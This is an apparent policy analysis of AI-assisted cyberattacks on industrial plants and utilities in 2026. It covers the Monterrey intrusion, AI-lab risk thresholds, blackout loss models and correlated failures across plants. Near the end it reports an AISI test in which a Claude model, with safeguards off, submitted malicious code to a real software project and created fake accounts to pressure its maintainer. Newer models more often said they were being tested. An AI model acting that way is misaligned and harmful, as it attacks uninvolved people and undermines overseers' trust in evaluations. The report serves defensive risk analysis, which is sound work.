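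Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs* quotes Siemens as saying that the agencies' advisory "does not describe new vulnerabilities" in its controllers. The company said attackers were using new techniques to exploit misconfigured or insecurely operated equipment, and a spokesman confirmed that these included the AI-generated code. Siemens has an obvious reason to blame its customers' settings, but the agencies agree that the flaws were already known.

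Many plants leave known flaws open for years, so an attacker who can quickly turn an old, public flaw into a working tool has many to exploit. Such plants depend on their internal network boundaries as well as the one facing the internet. Siemens tells customers to disconnect devices from any network with inadequate security, including unmaintained internal ones, or to add protection such as a firewall.

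### Evidence and headlines

A week after the advisory, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) carried a headline saying that AI was "supercharging hacks of everyday utilities". The article connected the AI-written scripts to the water attacks by saying the Siemens device had played a key role in them. However, the FBI had seen the late-July attacks only on controllers from another maker. A link is possible, because the Iranian campaign had earlier targeted Siemens controllers among others, and the August advisory lists water among the sectors under threat. Nobody has published evidence that AI wrote anything used in the attacks that caused towns to lose water pressure.

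The table compares what is public about each campaign, using the five stages of an attack.

| Campaign | Evidence that attackers used AI | Furthest stage reached | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey utility, January to February 2026 | Strong: more than 350 artefacts, mostly AI-written scripts | 1; attempt to reach 2 failed | Data theft; none known to the water supply |
| Iran-affiliated group, since March 2026 | None in the agencies' account of its methods | 4 | Disruption and financial loss in a few cases |
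| Water utilities, since 27 July 2026 | None in the FBI's notice | 4, and near 5 where residents had to boil water | Flooding, lost pressure, manual operation |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Moderate: the agencies' statement, without supporting detail | 3 | None reported |

The two campaigns that did physical harm are the two without evidence of AI use, and the best evidence of AI use comes from an intrusion that did no physical harm. This is a reason to doubt the headline, but it doesn't show that the other attackers worked without AI. An attacker who asks a model to explain an unfamiliar controller, then connects with the manufacturer's software, leaves the same traces as one who read the manual. Without something like the material Gambit recovered, investigators may never learn whether an attacker used AI.

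The experts Sabin interviewed made a more cautious claim than the one in the headline. They told her that AI is cutting the time and expertise attackers need to understand specialised equipment, but is not fundamentally changing how they get in. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks said that attackers might once have had to obtain the devices or study technical manuals. He had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the American water attacks and a break-in at a British power plant. The Telegraph reported that the break-in had led to a four-day shutdown. The type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown, so the British case provides little evidence about either segmentation or AI.

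### Faster attackers, or more capable ones?

Dragos concluded from its investigations, including Monterrey, that current AI models do not give attackers new industrial capabilities but do make OT more visible to intruders already in the office network. It has not seen autonomous AI disrupt infrastructure in a real attack. Dragos has a commercial interest in monitoring, which affects some parts of its argument more than others.

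Dragos sells protection and benefits when customers are alarmed, so its statement that AI brings no new industrial capability is more believable than the opposite would have been. The evidence also supports the statement, since Claude used only well-known techniques. Dragos also argues that plants relying on prevention alone will be increasingly at risk and need monitoring too. This argument favors its products, and the Monterrey case is weak support for it because a preventive control held there. The advice may still be sound, because a password offers no protection once an attacker has stolen it.

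Speed is probably the best-supported part of the finding, though nobody compared it with a person's speed. Dragos estimates that Claude cut tool-building from days or weeks to hours, and says that mapping a network by hand to find the industrial systems usually takes considerably longer. But a person who wanted those systems could search for them directly, as the Polish attackers did.

As far as anyone can tell, the Monterrey intruder wasn't looking for industrial systems. Claude did nothing that a specialist in industrial attacks could not have done, but "no new capability" is misleading because Claude supplied knowledge that this intruder apparently lacked. Criminals steal data from offices far more often than they attack plants, and many would not recognise an industrial gateway if they came across one. An AI that points it out could turn an ordinary data theft into an attempt on a water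 supply, though the thief might not want to go through with it.

The Monterrey intrusion can't establish Dragos's broader claim about what current models can provide, because Claude never reached a controller there and its ability to handle one went untested. The Cooling Tower and PLCBench results, published since then, are less reassuring. The Monterrey intruder worked in January and February, probably with weaker models than the best ones in those tests. Dragos's finding therefore describes well what attackers had done with AI by early 2026, but it is a poor guide to what they could do with it by the end of the year.

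### September to December 2026

There were more attacks on industrial equipment in the autumn, but apparently no public case of an AI agent crossing from an office network into a control network without a person directing it. The attackers who warmed supermarket refrigerators in Europe in October and November had no such boundary to cross. Unit 42 published its findings on the Iran-linked group on 30 November. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reported on 4 December that a prolific group had expanded its capabilities and that researchers now considered it a larger concern.

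One reason for the lack of such a case may be that attackers have easier options. Someone who can find a hundred controllers open to the internet has little use for an agent that can get past a firewall. If utilities follow the official advice and take those controllers off the internet, the easiest attacks will no longer work, and attackers will have to start from the office network, where the Monterrey intruder got the most help from AI. AI would then have more to do in the attacks that remain.

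## What the evidence implies for models of catastrophe

No cyberattack on a plant or utility, with or without AI, is publicly known to have killed anyone. Any estimate of the chance of a catastrophe therefore has to extrapolate from smaller events, and it depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe and on whether the defences of different sites fail separately or together.

### What counts as a catastrophe

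California's SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. The law, as archived in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property, in a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so an attack in which a person steered the agent would probably fall outside this clause, however much harm it did.

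AI companies mostly set their thresholds by what a model can do. OpenAI has two levels for cyberattacks, High and Critical. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, a model reaches High if it can build working attacks on well-defended systems using flaws that nobody has yet fixed, or can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into "enterprise or industrial networks". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can build working attacks using such flaws on many hardened critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a goal.

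OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before a model rated High is released, and a model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Later that month the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so these definitions may change.

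Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. It reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, so a blackout could be catastrophic under California law but fall far short of the policy's definition. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate document for SB 53, which sorts models into tiers. Although its main policy has no cyber threshold, the company delayed its next model by six weeks on 30 November to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

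Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

| Threshold | Mentions critical infrastructure? | Mentions hardened targets? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 definition | No | No |
| OpenAI, High | Not by name, but includes industrial networks | Yes, as "well-defended systems" |
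| OpenAI, Critical | Not by name, but includes "critical systems" | Yes |
| Anthropic's main policy | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | No | No |

A threshold based on hardened targets misses much of the danger to plants, because many plants are not hardened. The attackers who took over American water controllers in July 2026 found them on the open internet. A model could stay well below OpenAI's Critical level and still help someone repeat that attack in more places. The High level fits the risk better, though it still requires the intrusion to be complex and stealthy.

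Google DeepMind's wording covers weak targets as well as strong ones, but it is hard to apply. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so estimating it requires a model of what attacks on plants would cost. For example, using invented figures, if AI raised the yearly chance of a $100 billion blackout from 0.5% to 1%, the added expected harm would be $500 million a year, even though no such blackout would occur in most years.

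### What the loss models take for granted

The best-known public estimate for a blackout of that size is *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies. In the middle scenario of three, malware damages 50 generators, which removes about a tenth of generating capacity and brings down the grid that serves the eastern United States. Half of the power is back within three days and 90% after 21 days. Direct losses are $130 billion, and wider economic effects over five years bring the total to $544 billion.

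Lloyd's had experts design the attack and others review it, but deliberately published few details. The scenario assumes that attackers can reach the controls of 50 generators and know how to damage the machines from there, and that the protection on each machine fails. It is therefore a reasonable guide to the cost of a long blackout but a poor guide to its likelihood.

A threat model of the same kind of attack, written in 2024 during a two-week research sprint, tried to fill in those steps and found them much harder. It estimates that an attacker would need to destroy about 400 generators, eight times as many as in the Lloyd's scenario. Experts also disagree about whether a remote attacker can destroy a large generator at all. US government researchers wrecked one in a 2007 test, but they had turned off its protective equipment beforehand, and an attacker would have to disable that protection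 too.

The 2024 author was also more hopeful about recovery. Grid operators can usually end a cascading blackout within a day, because reserve plants replace the lost supply. An outage caused by widespread physical damage would last longer, because large generators and transformers take months to make. The author thought losses would probably reach $100 billion only if operators also kept sound equipment switched off for fear of damaging it. Colonial Pipeline's managers made a similar choice when they shut down a pipeline whose controls the criminals may never have reached.

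The analysis put the chance of such an attack at 0.1% to 1% a year and called this a subjective guess. At the time, OpenAI's newest models solved less than 4% of professional-level hacking exercises, and the analysis predicted they would be of limited use against a grid because they had seen little detailed information about its equipment. Agents have since completed an industrial cyber range and steered simulated processes that they had to learn by experiment, so this part of the estimate is out of date. The parts about spare capacity and repair hold up better because they do not depend on the attacker's skill.

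The 2025 Dragos risk report used insurance data to put the worldwide loss from a once-in-250-years event at $329.5 billion. Such an event has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, which is within the 2024 author's range, but the agreement means little because that range is for a single grid. The Dragos estimate also relies on only a decade of claims, a short record for judging such a rare event, and most of those claims date from before AI agents could help attackers much.

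| Model | Segmentation | Process knowledge | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's, 2015 | Attackers get past it and reach 50 generators | Attackers already have it | 90% of power back in 21 days |
| Grid threat model, 2024 | Attackers need many intrusions, but operators often misconfigure the boundary | Scarce, though a state could buy equipment to learn on | Usually within a day; months for large damaged machines |
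| Dragos, 2025 | As good as it was at the companies in the data | As good as it was among past attackers | Indirect effects, such as long shutdowns, cause about 70% of losses |

Most of the financial losses come from interrupted service. Indirect effects make up about three-quarters of the Lloyd's total, close to the 70% in the Dragos figures. This matters for SB 53, which counts damage to or loss of property. If a court decided that a week of cancelled business was neither, a blackout could cost tens of billions of dollars and still meet the law's definition only through deaths and injuries.

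Lost service can kill people too. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one person in 5,000 died when an attack cut off heating for several days in midwinter. In a network serving half a million people, about as many as depend on the large Polish heat plant, that would be 100 deaths with no equipment damaged. The independent safety equipment would have worked perfectly but not prevented these deaths, because engineers design it to protect people from hazards at the plant, not from a loss of heating.

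### A thousand plants

A simple calculation shows how the barriers combine. All the figures in it are invented.

Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 similar plants in a year. At each plant, the attacker has a 5% chance of crossing into OT. An attacker who gets across has a 50% chance of gaining control of a controller, and one who controls it has a 30% chance of causing a physical impact. If there is an impact, the safety equipment and the operators have a 5% chance of failing to prevent serious harm. The chance of serious harm at any one plant is:

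0.05 × 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.000375, or 0.0375%

The chance of serious harm at any one plant is 0.000375, or about one in 2,700. If the plants are independent, the chance that all 1,000 escape serious harm is (1 − 0.000375)^1,000, or about 69%, so the chance of serious harm at one or more is about 31%. The chance of serious harm at ten or more is about one in a hundred billion. Harm at a single town's water works would rarely reach SB 53's thresholds, so the chance of harm at ten or more plants is more relevant to catastrophe. Taken at face value, that figure means a catastrophe across many sites will not happen.

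Doubling the chance of any step, such as crossing into OT or a safety failure, doubles the chance of harm at a site. Laboratory tests give some idea of what the best agents can do at the first three steps, but none has tested an agent against an independent safety system. The chance of a safety failure is therefore the hardest figure to estimate, although it reduces the risk twentyfold in this example.

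### When plants fail together

The reassuring result depends on the attacker's chances of crossing into OT being independent from plant to plant. Suppose instead that all 1,000 plants bought their remote access from one supplier, which set it up the same way everywhere. There is a 5% chance that the set-up has a flaw that lets the attacker cross into OT at every plant. Otherwise the attacker cannot cross at any. The average chance of crossing is still 5% per plant, and every other figure stays the same.

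| Assumption | Harm at one or more plants | Harm at ten or more plants |
|---|---|---|
| Independent plants | 31% | 1 in 100 billion |
| Independent plants; the attacker always gains control and always has a physical impact | 92% | 1 in 3,700 |
| Shared flaw; the attacker's skill unchanged | 5% | 1 in 90 |

The attacker in the middle row has perfect skill at the two steps that need knowledge of controllers and processes. This raises the expected number of harmed plants almost sevenfold, yet harm at ten plants remains unlikely. With the shared flaw, the expected number is the same as in the first row, but harm at ten plants is about a billion times more likely. In years when the flaw exists, the attacker gets into every plant and harms seven or eight on average.

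The shared flaw also lowers the chance of harm at one or more plants from 31% to 5%. In 19 years out of 20, an observer would see no serious harm and might conclude that the plants were well defended. Years without serious harm are therefore weak evidence against a rare, widespread failure.

The flaw in this example is extreme, since few weaknesses affect every plant in a sector, but weaknesses shared by several plants are common. The FBI found that outside suppliers had given several of the water utilities attacked in July similar network set-ups, and in Poland companies used the same accounts at many wind and solar farms. NotPetya, the costliest cyberattack on record, spread in a similar way. Russian military intelligence released the malware against Ukraine in 2017, and it spread to companies around the world, causing more than $10 billion in damage by the US government's estimate. It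 did this by destroying data on ordinary computers, which required no knowledge of industrial processes.

AI adds another reason why attacks on different plants can succeed together. Human experts differ and improve gradually, but when a new AI model can work with a certain controller, every copy can do so from the day the model is released. Attackers' chances of success then rise simultaneously at every plant that uses that controller. A catastrophe model that applies an average success rate for AI attackers to each plant independently will leave out this correlation.

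Shared safety equipment would be even worse. If anyone who crossed the boundary could also defeat the safety system at every plant, the flaw in the example would lead to serious harm at about 150 plants instead of seven or eight. This is a strong argument for protection that doesn't rely on software, such as the float in the water tank. Floats can share a manufacturing defect, but nobody can trigger it in a thousand towns at once.

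### Expertise against repair

Until recently, an attacker who wanted to harm many plants had to use crude methods. TRITON took specialists a great deal of work and fitted one model of safety controller, while the attackers who locked water utilities out of their controllers did much the same thing everywhere. An AI agent that works out how to attack each plant as it goes could remove this limit. At the roughly $85 AISI paid for a long run in early 2026, one run against each of 1,000 plants would cost about $85,000.

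Differences between plants still protect them to some extent. Even the best agent in PLCBench was reliable on only some pairings of controller and process, and it had been told which states were harmful. A real plant's weak points are often unique to it. Crude attacks also do less damage than the number of victims suggests. The attacks on supermarket refrigerators hit hundreds of shops, but the estimated cost of the spoiled food was in the millions of dollars, far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold.

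People then limit the harm further, as staff did in Minot and at the smaller Polish heat plant, because a worker can still open a valve however skilled the attacker is.

But manual operation and repair also depend on shared resources. A contractor who can rebuild one plant's controls in three days would need four months to rebuild forty, and a neighbouring utility cannot lend its crews if it is under attack too. Few of the practitioners SANS surveyed were confident of operating manually for more than two days. Evidence that people can cope usually comes from incidents at one or a few sites, so it is a weaker guide to an attack on hundreds at once. Loss models that take repair times from single incidents will be too optimistic for the same reason as the independent calculation.

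AI probably raises the chance of widespread interruptions a good deal and the chance of widespread destruction much less. Interrupting a service takes little more than access to a controller, but destroying equipment or hurting people directly requires defeating protection that differs from plant to plant and, at better-protected plants, cannot be reached through a network. The most likely cause of a billion-dollar loss is therefore a long outage at many similar sites, and the outcome would depend at least as much on how quickly people could restore service as on what the agent knew about the process.

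These models all assume a person who wants to do harm, but in July 2026 an AI agent attacked a target without anyone's approval. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately enabled, when the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. These included submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, though AISI reported that no harm resulted. When AISI replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also more often said that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. The case can't be used to estimate how often AI agents would attack water works unprompted,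 because the target was not a plant and the public version of the model has safeguards. It does undermine the assumption that attacks stay rare because few capable people want to carry them out. Fear of retaliation might restrain a government, but it would not restrain an agent that nobody had ordered to attack, whereas a unidirectional gateway would stop both.

### Six or seven months

The companies' thresholds protect plants only as long as attackers depend on those companies' models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI put the gap between those models and open-weight ones at the upper end of the four to seven months that AISI had estimated in July. AISI had tested GPT-5.5, the best model in PLCBench, by May 2026, so if the same gap applied to industrial work, open-weight models would match GPT-5.5 by about the end of the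 year. Neither estimate comes from tests on plants, so the real gap there could be longer or shorter.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can remove its safeguards. If an attacker then runs the model privately, no company can refuse requests, close an account or record what the attacker does. Gambit recovered the Monterrey intruder's material from outside the AI companies, but private use generally leaves fewer people in a position to notice an attack.

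When Google DeepMind judges how much risk a release would add, it may consider whether other public models have the same abilities and weaker safeguards. That is logical for a single company, since a plant is no safer if one developer holds back what another has given away. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Anthropic makes a similar point in its policy by separating what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its six-week delay in November is about a fifth as long as the gap Epoch AI measured.

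Google DeepMind also recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that reaches its cyber level. It argues that stronger security would slow innovation and that automated defence and social adaptation could make up for a stolen model. This argument is more convincing for an office than for a plant. A plant that updates its controllers once a year, during a planned shutdown, might get one chance, or none, to do so between the release of a powerful closed model and the arrival of an open-weight equivalent.
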